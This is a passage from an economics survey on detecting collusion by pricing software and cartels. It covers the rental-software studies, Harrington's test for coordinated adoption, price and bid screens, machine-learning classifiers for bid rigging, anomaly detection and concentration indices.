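| Coordinated pricing | Higher rent, lower occupancy | Higher rent, lower occupancy | Rent rises, occupancy falls |

A study of the recovery alone could not have separated the two explanations by comparing adopters with other buildings, because both predict higher rents and lower occupancy among adopters.

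Calder-Wang and Kim compared adopters with buildings in the same city and rent bracket that never adopted. In 2009, during the downturn, adopters charged about 3.7% less, which supports the responsive pricing explanation. By 2015 they charged about 2.7% more, and their occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower.

The occupancy evidence for the downturn is weaker than the rent evidence. In the preferred estimate, adopters' occupancy was 0.4 points higher in 2009, but the standard error is about the same size, so the true difference could be zero. To deal with selective adoption, the researchers also used an instrument, the extent of software use in the other cities where a building's management company operates. With this instrument, the estimates show adopters' rents about 16% lower in 2009 and no gain in occupancy. Adopters cut rents in the recession under every method, but the estimated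 size of the cut varies.

The comparison between neighbourhoods favours coordination. When the share of apartments using YieldStar in a census tract (a small neighbourhood) rose by 10 percentage points, YieldStar users charged about 0.4% more and had occupancy 0.4 percentage points lower. For LRO the figures were 0.7% and 0.6 points. The rival product's share had no clear effect at this level. If the software had spread fastest where demand was growing, occupancy should have risen along with rents. Rising costs in the same neighbourhoods could still produce this pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim turned to a conduct test.

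### The conduct test and the $25 markup

The test follows the method of Backus and colleagues. It uses data from ten cities to compare two models of how landlords using the same software set rents, one in which each maximises its own profit and one in which they maximise their joint profit. It uses only these landlords' pricing conditions, so it does not assume that other landlords price well. A test statistic above 1.96 favours the joint-profit model.

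| Models compared | Years | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| LRO users: own profit against joint profit | 2009–2017 | 2.21 |
| RealPage users: own profit against joint profit | 2009–2017 | 2.82 |
| All users after the merger: own profit against joint profit | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |
| RealPage and LRO: separate groups against one group | 2009–2017 | 0.46 |

Before the merger, the data favoured joint pricing within each product's users and gave no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. The paper's text gives slightly higher values for the first two tests, 2.67 and 2.93. The sampling errors come from only 50 resamples of the data, so the LRO result of 2.21 is not reliably above the cut-off. The test still favoured joint pricing when the researchers treated each management company as a single owner, to check whether hidden common ownership explained the result.

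The merger offered another test, because if a vendor coordinates its users, combining two vendors should raise rents most where both already had many users. Calder-Wang and Kim found no such effect on rents or occupancy. The users may not have been coordinating, or the merger may have changed little about how either product set rents, since RealPage kept the two systems and their databases separate.

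For 2019, joint pricing implies a markup $24.90 a month higher than own-profit pricing does, or about 1.4% of the average rent of $1,798. Both markups are calculated, so the difference is not an observed overcharge. Across 4.2 million apartments, it comes to about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year, though the paper gives the yearly total as $1.5 billion. Calder-Wang and Kim think the figure is probably a lower bound, because landlords without the software would also raise rents when adopters did.

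The estimated markup is small because tenants have many other places to go. In the demand model, a building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 3.3% of its tenants, which implies a competitive margin of roughly $550 a month. About 79% of departing tenants move to housing outside the data set. If only 4% move to a building with the same software, taking that building's profit into account adds about $25 to the margin.

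Estimates of this kind are sensitive to the demand figures. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing (2024)*, by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, tried to isolate the cost of coordination rather than the software's overall effect on rents. It put the share of American multifamily rentals using a RealPage algorithm at nearly one in four. Its calculation was not independent of Calder-Wang and Kim, because it took the response of demand from the 2024 version of their paper, according to the Council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing (2024)*. In that version, a building that raised its rent by 1% lost 4.79% of its tenants, but if all the buildings did so, they lost 1.93% in total. The Council assumed that coordinating landlords face a response between those two numbers, depending on the software's market share.

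The 2026 version replaces these numbers with 3.26 and 1.30. At a market share of one quarter, a standard markup formula then gives an overcharge of about 8.5%, up from about 5%. The 1.30 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. If 79% of departing tenants leave the group of buildings, a 1% rent rise across the group should drive away roughly 2.6% of its tenants. Using 2.6 instead of 1.30 lowers the overcharge to about 2.4%, much closer to the full model's 1.4%.

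### Could better information explain the rents?

Some economists think shared software may make landlords compete harder. Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol modelled markets such as rental housing, where each seller has a fixed number of units that become free again over time. According to a summary in Managerial Econ (2026), they found that landlords who share occupancy data compete based on actual conditions instead of average ones, which intensifies competition. Larger scale also pools the risk of weak demand, which raises occupancy and lowers prices.

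Their model also includes a reason why coordination might add little to landlords' profits. A landlord who raises the rent loses tenants to rivals only if those rivals have room. The average building in Calder-Wang and Kim's data has 194 apartments and is 93% full, so it can take in about 13 more households. A PYMNTS article argues that this explains the small markup, since nearly full buildings are poor substitutes for each other.

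That would make the harm from coordination smaller, but it doesn't explain why the conduct test favoured joint pricing. It also doesn't obviously explain why adopters had more empty apartments where more of their neighbours used the same software. A landlord might keep an apartment empty for a while in the hope of a better tenant, and software could encourage this without any coordination. But this would explain the neighbourhood results only if the incentive to wait grew as neighbours adopted the same product.

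*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the two effects without knowing what information each landlord had. It uses Bayes correlated equilibrium, a concept from game theory in which a hypothetical mediator privately recommends a price to each seller. The equilibrium covers every pattern of recommendations that sellers would follow out of self-interest alone, whatever information the mediator reveals. The paper works out which costs could make the observed rents fit such a pattern. If no plausible cost could, better information is not enough to explain the rents, and landlords must have expected some punishment for undercutting.

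### Harrington's test for coordinated adoption

The rental and petrol studies examine how sellers priced after they had the software, while Harrington asks whether the sellers agreed to adopt it together. His answer depends on what a vendor gains from high prices. A company that writes its own pricing algorithm wants to profit from using it, while a vendor wants to profit from selling it and can charge each client no more than the software is worth to that client.

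In Harrington's model, a firm that charges $p$ sells $a - bp + dR$ units, where $R$ is its rivals' average price and $b > d > 0$. The strength of demand, $a$, has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each unit costs $c$. A share $\theta$ of firms adopts the software, which sets prices using the current value of $a$. The other firms don't know $a$ when they set prices, so they charge the same price in all conditions.

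Suppose the software charges $P$ on average and adds $\gamma$ for each unit by which demand exceeds its mean. A firm deciding alone compares its profit with the software to what it would earn by charging the best single price $p^*$ while its rivals keep using the software. Harrington's expression for the difference can be rearranged as

$$\text{value of adopting}=\sigma^2\gamma\,[1-(b-d\theta)\gamma]-b\,(P-p^*)^2$$

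The first term is the benefit of following demand. The second is a penalty for any average price other than the firm's own best choice. If the vendor raises $P$ above that, clients earn more, but a firm that declines the software earns more still, because its rivals are now expensive and it is free to undercut them. The vendor therefore sets $P = p^*$. All firms then charge the same on average, and the price is the competitive one:

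$$P=\frac{\mu+bc}{2b-d}$$

The adoption share $\theta$ does not appear in this formula, so adopters' average price stays the same however many firms adopt.

Now suppose the firms have agreed that either all of them will adopt or none will. No member can stay out and undercut the others, so the vendor can charge most for software that maximises the adopters' joint profit. When they all raise their prices by one unit, each loses only $b-d\theta$ sales instead of $b$, since some departing customers go to other adopters. With $p_{NA}$ as the price of the remaining firms, the adopters' average price becomes

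$$P=\frac{\mu+(b-d\theta)c+d(1-\theta)\,p_{NA}}{2(b-d\theta)}$$

As $\theta$ grows, the group loses fewer sales to outsiders and charges more. With the values Harrington uses in his diagrams ($b=1$, $d=0.75$, $c=10$, $\mu=100$), the average prices are:

| Share of firms adopting | Everyone, independent adoption | Adopters, coordinated adoption | Non-adopters, coordinated adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
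| 25% | 88 | 97 | 89 |
| 50% | 88 | 113 | 94 |
| 75% | 88 | 142 | 105 |

The table suggests three possible signs of an agreement: adopters' prices rise with adoption, other firms' prices rise with adoption, and adopters charge more than other firms. Harrington recommends testing for the first. The second may not show up clearly because firms without the software may be slow to react. The third may be absent even when adopters are colluding, because adopters may charge less than other firms if low-cost firms are more likely to adopt.

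### What the adoption test needs

An investigator needs to know who adopted the software, what prices adopters charged, and what else affected those prices. The adoption share must also vary over time or between markets. Authorities can obtain the client list and prices from the vendor and its clients through legal discovery.

The sample has to include weak and strong demand in their usual proportions. Even with independent adoption, the software responds more strongly to demand as more firms adopt. If demand is 10 units above its mean, the independent price is about 94 when 25% of firms have adopted and 99 when 75% have. An investigator with data only from a boom would therefore see prices rise with adoption and might wrongly infer an agreement.

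Selective adoption can bias the test in either direction. If high-cost firms adopt first, the average cost of adopters falls as others join, which can hide an agreement. If low-cost firms adopt first, the average rises, which can create a false alarm. The test also fails if every firm in the market belongs to the cartel and only some use the software, because prices are then at the monopoly level whatever the adoption share.

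Authorities that can query the software can test it without market prices, by feeding it a range of demand conditions and comparing its prices at low and high adoption shares. If firms adopted the software independently, a higher share raises the price only when demand is above its mean, whereas if they coordinated adoption, it raises the price in nearly all conditions. The test requires either an algorithm that takes the adoption share as an input or saved versions from different dates.

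Harrington says that Assad and her colleagues have already applied the main test to German petrol and found that adopters charged more where more firms had adopted. Calder-Wang and Kim's neighbourhood comparison is very similar. Their occupancy result strengthens it, because in Harrington's model adopters' sales fall as adoption spreads only if the adopters coordinate. When firms adopt independently, adopters' sales do not depend on the share of firms that have adopted, even in a boom.

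A positive result does not by itself show that firms agreed to adopt the software. Harrington's model assumes that the vendor designs the pricing rule and that each firm correctly estimates what it would earn without the software. If the agents keep learning after installation, as those of Calvano and colleagues did, stations that adopted independently could come to charge high prices later. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that a vendor might instead recommend coordinated prices to demonstrate its value and keep its existing clients. This could work if landlords judge the software by how much their profits rise after adopting it, without considering what they could earn by dropping it and undercutting the landlords who still use it.

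Harrington accepts that other models may not support the test and calls for more research. A defendant in litigation over hotel pricing retained him after he began the study, but he states that no outside party funded or reviewed the work. He presents the test as circumstantial evidence to use alongside other evidence, or as a first screen for markets worth investigating.

### The same prices from different mechanisms

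Pricing software can raise prices without learning. Calder-Wang and Kim cite two studies, one by Leon Musolff on online commerce and one by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, that found repricers can lead to higher prices. Repricers are programs that follow a fixed rule based on a rival's price. RealPage, by contrast, says that a building's own supply and demand matter much more to its product than competitors' rents, and that it uses pooled rent data to estimate how tenants respond to price.

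Calder-Wang and Kim could not tell whether the software estimates how many tenants one building would lose by raising its rent alone or how many all its clients would lose by raising rents together. The first estimate should lead to own-profit pricing, while the second would lead the software to recommend joint-profit prices even if nobody intended to coordinate. Ordinary statistical errors, such as estimating demand without an instrument or running price experiments on many buildings at once, could have a similar effect.

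The result for LRO also makes it harder to attribute joint pricing to the sharing of private data. In its complaint against RealPage, the Department of Justice said that LRO did not need the same type and quantity of confidential data from competitors as YieldStar did. Yet the conduct test favoured joint pricing among LRO users too. If that result is sound, the cause may be something the two products had in common, such as how they estimated demand.

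Yearly rents cannot show whether landlords punished a rival who undercut them, so the rental study does not establish collusion in Harrington's sense. Calder-Wang and Kim say they do not detect an act of coordination and cannot judge whether the pricing was legal. They say a positive conduct test could help justify a deeper investigation, in which an authority would subpoena the algorithm to learn how it calculates rents.

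## Statistical screens on prices and bids

Conduct tests need estimates of demand and variables that shift markups, and Harrington's adoption test needs a list of the software's users. An agency deciding which of several hundred markets to investigate seldom has any of these, but it can usually collect prices and, in public procurement, can often see the losing bids. Screens search such data for patterns that past cartels left. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues note in *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (2022) that a suspicious result may help an authority obtain a warrant or persuade a cartel member to apply for leniency, even if it cannot support a prosecution on its own.

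### Unusually steady prices

In the 1970s, the US Department of Justice had a unit that investigated identical bids for government contracts. In six years it did not uncover a single conspiracy, according to Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2005), in *A Variance Screen for Collusion*. They proposed measuring how much a price varies over time, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the price divided by its mean:

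$$CV=\frac{s}{\bar p}$$

The idea came from a case in which suppliers rigged bids for frozen fish sold to the US military. When the conspiracy collapsed, the average price of perch fell by 16%, from $3.54 to $2.97 a pound, while its standard deviation rose from 8 cents to 28 cents. The coefficient of variation therefore rose from 2.2% to 9.5%. The price of fresh perch, which served as the measure of cost, also became more variable, but not by enough to explain the change.

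Cartel members have to agree on each price change, which gives them a reason to make few. They may also pass on only part of a cost increase to avoid making customers suspicious. The two-seller logit market suggests that collusive prices can be stable even without meetings, because the monopoly price there responds much less to cost than the competitive price does. If cost has a standard deviation of 0.10, the price's coefficient of variation is about 6% under competition and 1.5% under full collusion.

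Abrantes-Metz and colleagues applied the screen to prices from 1996 to 2002 at 279 petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky. They looked for neighbouring stations with high average prices and little variation, and found none. The highest coefficient of variation was only about one and a half times the lowest, compared with a more than fourfold difference for perch. The most expensive stations were mostly on major roads without a close competitor. Some stations had steadier prices than others, but a chain that sets its stations' prices centrally could produce that without collusion. The stations may have been competing, or the screen may have failed, and the researchers end by doubting whether screening is a good use of enforcement resources.

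Software makes the screen harder to interpret. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues argued that if changing or coordinating prices is costly, even a cartel that knew about the screen would find it costly to disguise low variance. A pricing agent can change prices at almost no cost. Suppose the two sellers in the logit market each switch at random between 1.81 and 2.04 instead of staying at the monopoly price of 1.925. Their coefficient of variation rises from zero to 6%, about the competitive figure, yet they keep about 97% of the monopoly profit because profit is nearly flat around its peak. The main drawback for them is that random switching would make real undercutting harder to recognise.

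Price cycles can even reverse the screen's ranking. If two sellers repeatedly lower their prices evenly from 1.90 to 1.60 and then raise them straight back to 1.90, their average price is 1.75, well above the competitive 1.473, and their coefficient of variation is about 5%. Two competing agents with constant costs that have settled at 1.473 have a coefficient of zero.

Frequent repricing also produces less evidence than the number of prices suggests. If consecutive prices have correlation $\rho$, and the correlation decays geometrically as prices get further apart in time, $n$ prices estimate an average about as precisely as $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho = 0.99$, the 1,440 minute-by-minute prices in a day are equivalent to only about 7 independent prices. An auditor who treated all 1,440 as independent could mistake ordinary drift for a significant pattern.

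### Sudden changes in price

A cartel may leave a structural break in prices when it forms and another when it collapses. One version of the test, which Ortner and colleagues describe, flags a market if there is a date $S$ that separates all earlier winning bids $w_t$ from all later ones $w_s$ by more than a fixed amount $\eta$:

$$|w_t-w_s|>\eta\quad\text{for all } t<S\le s$$

Breaks also have innocent causes. The economics consultancy Oxera (2018) mentions technology shifts and firms leaving the market. Adopting pricing software is itself a technology shift, so a break on the day the software goes live might reflect better forecasting, a new fixed rule or coordination. Learning agents might also reach high prices without any break. The agents in Calvano and colleagues' study took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and such a slow rise has no single break date to detect.

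Ortner and colleagues also show that a break test can help a cartel. Suppose two firms with no costs bid repeatedly for a contract worth at most 1, and value next period's profit at 40% of today's. If they share the contracts at a price of 1, each expects 0.5 a period, which is worth 0.83 in total. A firm that undercuts wins a whole contract immediately and earns 1, so the agreement fails and the price falls to zero. Now suppose an authority announces a heavy penalty for both firms if the price ever breaks. Undercutting would start a price war, which would show up as a break and trigger the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, neither firm undercuts, and the authority's threat sustains an agreement that would otherwise have failed.

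### The shape of the bids in a tender

In procurement, an auditor can also compare the bids that different firms submit for one contract, since coordination can affect them. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) describes a road-building cartel in the Swiss region of See-Gaster whose members met once or twice a month with a list of upcoming contracts and put one or two stars beside those they wanted. The cartel then chose a winner, and the other bidders submitted deliberately losing bids, called cover bids, usually at least 2–3% above the winner's.

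Cover bidding tends to squeeze the bids together while leaving a gap below the losing ones. The relative distance measures the gap between the lowest bid $b_1$ and the second lowest $b_2$ against the standard deviation of the losing bids:

$$RD=\frac{b_2-b_1}{s_{\text{losing}}}$$

Skewness measures whether the bids have a longer tail on the high side (positive) or the low side (negative):

$$\text{skewness}=\frac{n}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{b_i-\bar b}{s}\right)^3$$

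Suppose five firms bid for a road contract, with bids in thousands of francs. Under competition they bid 100, 103, 109, 115 and 123. The mean is 110, and the squared differences from it add up to 344. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 9.27, so the coefficient of variation is 9.27/110, or 8.4%. When they rig the tender, they bid 120, 124, 126, 127 and 128. The mean is then 125 and the standard deviation 3.16, so the coefficient of variation falls to 2.5%.

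| Screen | Competitive bids | Rigged bids |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| Gap between the two lowest bids, as a share of the lowest | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Relative distance | 0.35 | 2.3 |
| Skewness | 0.5 | −1.2 |

The percentage gap is almost the same in both tenders and is informative only when compared with the spread of the losing bids. Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, found a similar pattern in 584 Swiss construction tenders. The coefficient of variation averaged 3.4% in cartel periods and 8.1% in competitive ones, and the relative distance averaged 2.7 and 0.8. The average percentage gap was slightly smaller under collusion, at 3.9% compared with 4.9%.

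Honest bidders can produce either pattern. If one firm owns an asphalt plant near the site and its rivals all have to buy from the same distant supplier, the lowest bid will be well below a tight group of losing bids.

Bidding agents that share a cost forecast would also submit similar bids, but they would not necessarily leave a gap. If a shared forecast pulled the five competitive bids towards their mean until the coefficient of variation fell to 2.5%, the relative distance would still be 0.35 and the skewness 0.5, since neither depends on the overall spread. An auditor who looks only at variance could therefore mistake a shared forecast for a cartel, and checking the relative distance would help avoid that error.

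Switzerland's competition commission opened its See-Gaster investigation in 2013, essentially on the basis of a statistical analysis of bids, and ended it in 2016 with fines of more than 5 million francs. The analysis missed two of the eight cartel members, one because it had not bid in the tenders analysed and the other because it took part in too few suspicious ones.

### Training a classifier on known cartels

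An agency that uses several screens has to decide how much weight to give each. Supervised learning sets the weights from past tenders that researchers have labelled as collusive or competitive. An algorithm learns from some of these tenders which combinations of screen results are associated with collusion, and the researchers then test it on the rest.

Huber and Imhof tested two methods that use screens to classify tenders as collusive or competitive. One was lasso regression, which drops predictors that add little, and the other averaged several kinds of model. The data were 299 tenders from four cartels and 285 from after those cartels had ended. They trained both methods on a random 75% of the tenders and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. Both classified 84% of the test tenders correctly. The coefficient of variation and a variant of the relative distance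 were the most important screens, but removing both hardly changed the accuracy because other screens took their place.

By default, the classifiers flagged a tender if they estimated the probability of collusion at 50% or more. At this cut-off, they missed 14–17% of the rigged tenders and wrongly flagged 15–18% of the competitive ones. Raising the cut-off to 70% reduced wrongful flags to about 10% of competitive tenders but doubled the misses to about 30% of rigged ones. At 80%, the classifiers missed 40–45% of the rigged tenders.

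The random split makes the task easier than a real search because tenders from the same cartel appear in both the training and test data, whereas an agency looking for an unknown cartel has no examples from it to train on. *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging* (Huber and Imhof, 2021) trained an image-recognition network on plots of firms' bids against each other. The network was about 90% accurate when trained and tested in the same country, either Switzerland or Japan. Accuracy fell to 85–86% when it was trained in Japan and tested in Switzerland, and to 79% in the other direction.

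A classifier trained on one market can work in another only if collusion changes bids in the same way in both. Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, checked 13 markets in seven countries and found the same change in 12 of them, although the typical values of the screens differed even within a country. The exception was an American school-milk market, where rigged and competitive bids had similar distributions and their model performed poorly.

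All these accuracy figures come from procurement auctions, most of them for construction work, so they do not measure how well the classifiers would detect collusion among pricing agents. Simulations could supply labelled examples of colluding software, but a classifier trained on one kind of learning agent might detect collusion only by agents of that kind, much as one trained on Swiss tenders is less accurate on Japanese ones.

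### When only some bidders collude

The cartels in Huber and Imhof's 2019 data were complete, meaning that every bidder in a rigged tender belonged to the cartel. A single outsider's bid can hide the pattern. Suppose a sixth firm, unaware of the agreement, bids 140 in the rigged tender above and loses. The coefficient of variation rises from 2.5% to 5.3%, and the relative distance falls from 2.3 to 0.6. An earlier Swiss rule flagged a tender if the coefficient was below 6% and the relative distance above 1. It would have flagged the tender with the original five bids, but not with the sixth added, because the relative distance is then too low.

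To simulate a cartel facing outsiders, Wallimann and colleagues added simulated competitive bids to tenders that a complete cartel had rigged in the canton of Ticino. With three added bids, the Swiss rule was no more accurate than a coin toss and flagged only about 15% of the rigged tenders. In real tenders where cartel members had faced outsiders, a machine-learning method based on the screens of Huber and Imhof classified 61–77% correctly, and it was less accurate when there were more outsiders.

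To fix this, they calculate each screen for every group of three or four bids within a tender and give the classifier the average, median, lowest and highest values. In the example, one of the 15 groups of four bids (124, 126, 127 and 128) has a coefficient of variation of only 1.4%. The method raised accuracy on the real tenders to 67–84%. Imhof and Wallimann (2021), in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, classified groups of bidders rather than tenders and were right for 90% of the groups in Swiss, Japanese and Italian data.

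Real cartels also respond to outsiders. The See-Gaster members sometimes chose to compete for a contract when many other firms were interested in it. Wallimann and colleagues think this may explain why even their improved method did worse with more outsiders in the real tenders, but not in the simulated ones.

### Independent and exchangeable bids

In a sealed-bid auction, competing firms cannot see each other's bids. Once an auditor has accounted for everything that affects their costs, knowing that one firm bid unusually high should not help to predict another's bid. In 2003 the economists Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye turned this into two tests. Both start from an equation for each firm's bids, which in simplified form is

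$$b_{it}=\alpha+\beta_i x_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $b_{it}$ is firm $i$'s bid in tender $t$, and $x_{it}$ measures the firm's costs, for example by its distance from the site. The residual $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the part of the bid that $x_{it}$ does not explain. The independence test checks whether two firms' residuals are correlated. The exchangeability test checks whether $\beta_i$ is the same for both firms, because two competitors in the same position should respond to costs in the same way.

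A firm that submits cover bids bases them on the winner's bid instead of its own costs, which can affect both tests. Its residuals may rise and fall with the winner's, and its bids may barely respond to its own distance from the site.

Correlated residuals can also come from a cost the auditor left out, such as a rise in the price of diesel. Good cost data are hard to find. *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?* (2015) applied the tests to Californian highway contracts, where the correlation between bids and distance was only 0.012. Chance also produces false alarms. Twenty honest firms make 190 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of such pairs would flag about 9 or 10.

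The tests can also miss cartels. Huber and Imhof (2021) report that the tests failed to detect colluding pairs of firms in the Ticino cartel. In theory, a cartel could pass both tests if each member worked out its competitive bid and added 30%, because the residuals would remain independent and every firm would still respond to costs in the same way.

The independence test is not valid for agents that post prices openly, because an agent that competes by undercutting its cheapest rival by one cent has a price almost perfectly correlated with that rival's. Even when agents submit sealed bids, honest agents that share a forecast will have correlated residuals whenever the forecast is wrong. To account for this, the auditor would need to include the forecast in $x_{it}$.

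### The gap above the winning bid

Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, developed tests that work without cost data and make few assumptions about what bidders know. They began with a pattern in Japanese public works auctions. For each bid, they calculated the margin of victory or defeat:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{own bid}-\text{lowest rival bid}}{\text{reserve price}}$$

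The reserve price is the most the buyer will pay. A negative $\Delta$ means the firm won. In about 7,000 city auctions and 78,000 national ones, surprisingly few values were close to zero, so the losing bids were usually not close to the winning bid.

To see why this is suspicious, let $D(b)$ be the probability that a firm wins with a bid of $b$, and let $c$ be its cost. Its expected profit is $D(b)(b-c)$. At the bid that maximises this profit,

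$$\frac{b\,D'(b)}{D(b)}=-\frac{b}{b-c}$$

The left side is the percentage change in the chance of winning when the bid rises by 1%. Since the cost lies between zero and the bid, the right side is −1 or lower. A firm that won 300 contracts should therefore have lost at least about 3 of them if it had bid 1% more. If no rival came within 1% of any of its winning bids, it would have lost none, so it could have earned more by bidding higher. A competing firm would not consistently pass up that profit, but a designated winner might, since its rivals have agreed to let it win.

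In the same data, lower bids could also have been profitable. In the city auctions, a 2% cut would have raised the average bidder's chance of winning by 349%. A bidder's expected profit would have risen unless the bidder's costs exceeded about 97% of the original bid. Chassang and colleagues found that tests based on bid cuts generally revealed more about competition than tests based on bid increases, and that using both worked best.

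The gap also fits other evidence of collusion. It was larger among bids above 90% of the reserve price than among those below 80%. Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national data, and in three of them the gap disappeared after the investigation began. The fourth group denied the charges and seems to have continued colluding for some time. Rounded bids and later renegotiation did not explain the gap.

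Chassang and colleagues caution that failing their tests does not necessarily mean collusion. They assume that winning one contract does not change a firm's later costs, but a firm with limited capacity might bid high because winning today would leave it unable to take a better contract next month.

Simple software could also produce the gap. An agent that always undercuts the cheapest visible rival by 1% leaves a 1% gap. Agents that choose from a short list of prices also leave gaps. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the 15 available prices were about 0.04 apart, or 2–3% of the price.

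### Cartels that know the screen

A gap may mean that a cartel has adapted to another screen. If regulators look for bids that are too close together, a cartel can tell its members to keep their bids apart. Ortner and colleagues suggest that this could explain the missing bids in Japan. Kawai and Nakabayashi found that after the authorities intervened, firms' bids passed a test for bid rigging. But other evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and had changed their bids to hide it.

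Ortner and colleagues recommend asymptotically safe tests. With enough data, a firm that bids competitively is almost certain to pass such a test, even if its rivals are colluding. Under the structural-break test, a firm that left the cartel shared the penalty for the price war that followed, so the cartel could use the authority's penalty as a threat against it. A safe test removes this threat because a firm that leaves and starts competing would pass. The missing-bids test is asymptotically safe.

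This guarantee may not protect learning agents. The definition counts a firm as competitive only if each of its bids is the most profitable response to its rivals, given what it knows. An agent that is still trying out prices at random often makes a less profitable choice, so it could fail a safe test without colluding. An authority would need to exclude the learning period or allow for experimentation when setting the cut-off.

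### Anomaly detection

Unsupervised anomaly detection needs no examples of past cartels. An analyst models normal behaviour and flags departures from it. For the price $p_{it}$ of seller $i$ at time $t$, a simple version calculates

$$z_{it}=\frac{p_{it}-\hat p(x_{it})}{\hat\sigma}$$

where $\hat p(x_{it})$ is the price that the model predicts from public information, such as wholesale cost and the day of the week, and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the residuals. If $\hat\sigma$ is 2 cents, a price 7 cents above the prediction scores 3.5, far enough from normal for most analysts to look into it.

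The US Federal Trade Commission has monitored petrol prices in a similar way. According to Abrantes-Metz and colleagues, it compared prices in selected cities with those in reference cities that had too many sellers for collusion to be likely, and examined any unusual differences. As of 2005, the anomalies had been short-lived or had obvious explanations, such as a broken pipeline or a refinery outage. With pricing agents, a faulty data feed or a software update could cause similar alarms.

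Successful collusion may not look anomalous. Suppose every station in a town has charged an extra 5 cents since before the data begin. A model trained on these data treats the 5 cents as part of the normal price, so the residuals show nothing unusual. Training the model on another town would avoid this only if the stations there are competing and have similar costs. Finding a comparison market for difference in differences poses the same problem. An anomaly may still be a useful lead. A few days of very low prices in an otherwise steady market could be a punishment for undercutting, but they could also be a clearance sale.

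Detectors that study several sellers together can end up flagging the competitor. For two sellers whose scores normally have a correlation of $\rho$, a common measure of how unusual a pair of scores is (the squared Mahalanobis distance) is

$$d^2=\frac{z_1^2+z_2^2-2\rho z_1z_2}{1-\rho^2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.8 and both prices are one standard deviation above their predictions, $d^2$ is 1.1, which is unremarkable. If one price is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, $d^2$ is 10, beyond the usual 1% cut-off of 9.2. In a town where sellers' prices have always moved together, the detector would therefore miss a joint price rise and flag the day when one seller's price diverged. Agents that match each other almost instantly might have a correlation of 0.99. If one price is then just 0.3 standard deviations above its prediction and the other 0.3 below, $d^2$ is 18,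 so a brief delay in one seller's data feed could trigger the alarm.

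## Concentration measures and counting independent sellers

Screens on prices and bids start from a list of sellers and look for signs that those sellers are not competing. The list may overstate how many independent sellers there are. Ten shops that let one company set their prices may not be ten competitors, and forty bidders registered in an auction may represent far fewer people. A concentration measure reduces a list of sellers to one number, so its value depends on who counts as a separate seller.

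### The Herfindahl index

The most common measure is the Herfindahl index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares $s_i$:

$$HHI=\sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the sellers' squared market shares. With ten equal sellers, it is $10\times 0.1^2 = 0.10$. Suppose seven of them let one vendor set their prices, and an auditor counts the seven as a single seller with 70% of the market. The index becomes $0.7^2 + 3\times 0.1^2 = 0.52$. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal sellers that would produce the same value, which here falls from 10 to 1.9.

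American agencies use percentage shares, which would turn these figures into 1,000 and 5,200. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) explains that the 2010 merger guidelines called a market highly concentrated above 2,500, while the 2023 guidelines presume harm from a significant merger that leaves the index above 1,800. The index for the ten sellers would therefore rise from well below both thresholds to far above them without any change of ownership.

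Whether the seven should count as one depends on how the vendor sets their prices. Grouping two sellers adds twice the product of their shares to the index, so the 21 pairs among the seven add 0.42. If each client gives its fellow clients' profit a weight of $\kappa$, as in the conduct tests, a natural compromise is to add only that fraction:

$$HHI_\kappa = 0.10+0.42\,\kappa$$

In the textbook model where sellers choose quantities, the average margin as a share of price equals this adjusted index divided by the price sensitivity of demand. If a 1% price rise across the market cuts sales by 2%, the margin is 5% when $\kappa$ is 0 and 26% when it is 1. In Harrington's model of independent adoption, the vendor sets competitive prices on average, so the right index would be 0.10, its value when $\kappa$ is 0. Investigators can't determine $\kappa$ from the index and need a conduct test or access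 to the software.

Coordination also changes the sellers' market shares. In the logit market with ten sellers instead of two, the competitive price is about 1.28. If seven sellers maximise their joint profit, they charge about 1.50 and the other three charge 1.30. The seven lose customers, and their share of sales drops from 70% to 51%. Counting them as one seller then gives an index of 0.34, compared with 0.52 at the competitive shares. An auditor who counts ten separate sellers gets 0.12, only slightly above the competitive value of 0.10, although seven sellers have raised their prices by 18%.

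### Why fewer sellers make collusion easier

In the same market, the temptation to undercut depends on the number of sellers. The last column below gives the lowest discount factor at which the threat of permanent competitive pricing keeps every seller at the monopoly price.

| Equal sellers | HHI | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.39 |
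| 3 | 0.33 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 2.23 | 0.75 |

With two sellers, the most profitable undercut raises a seller's profit for one period by 22%. With ten, it more than triples the seller's profit for that period, because the seller's share of customers rises from 8% to 56%. Each seller therefore has to value future profits more to resist undercutting when there are ten sellers than when there are two.

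High concentration is neither necessary nor sufficient for collusion. At the discount factor of 0.95 that Calvano and colleagues gave their agents, even ten sellers could in theory hold the monopoly price. And if two sellers offer identical products and care only about today's profit, competition can push the price down to cost even at an HHI of 0.50.

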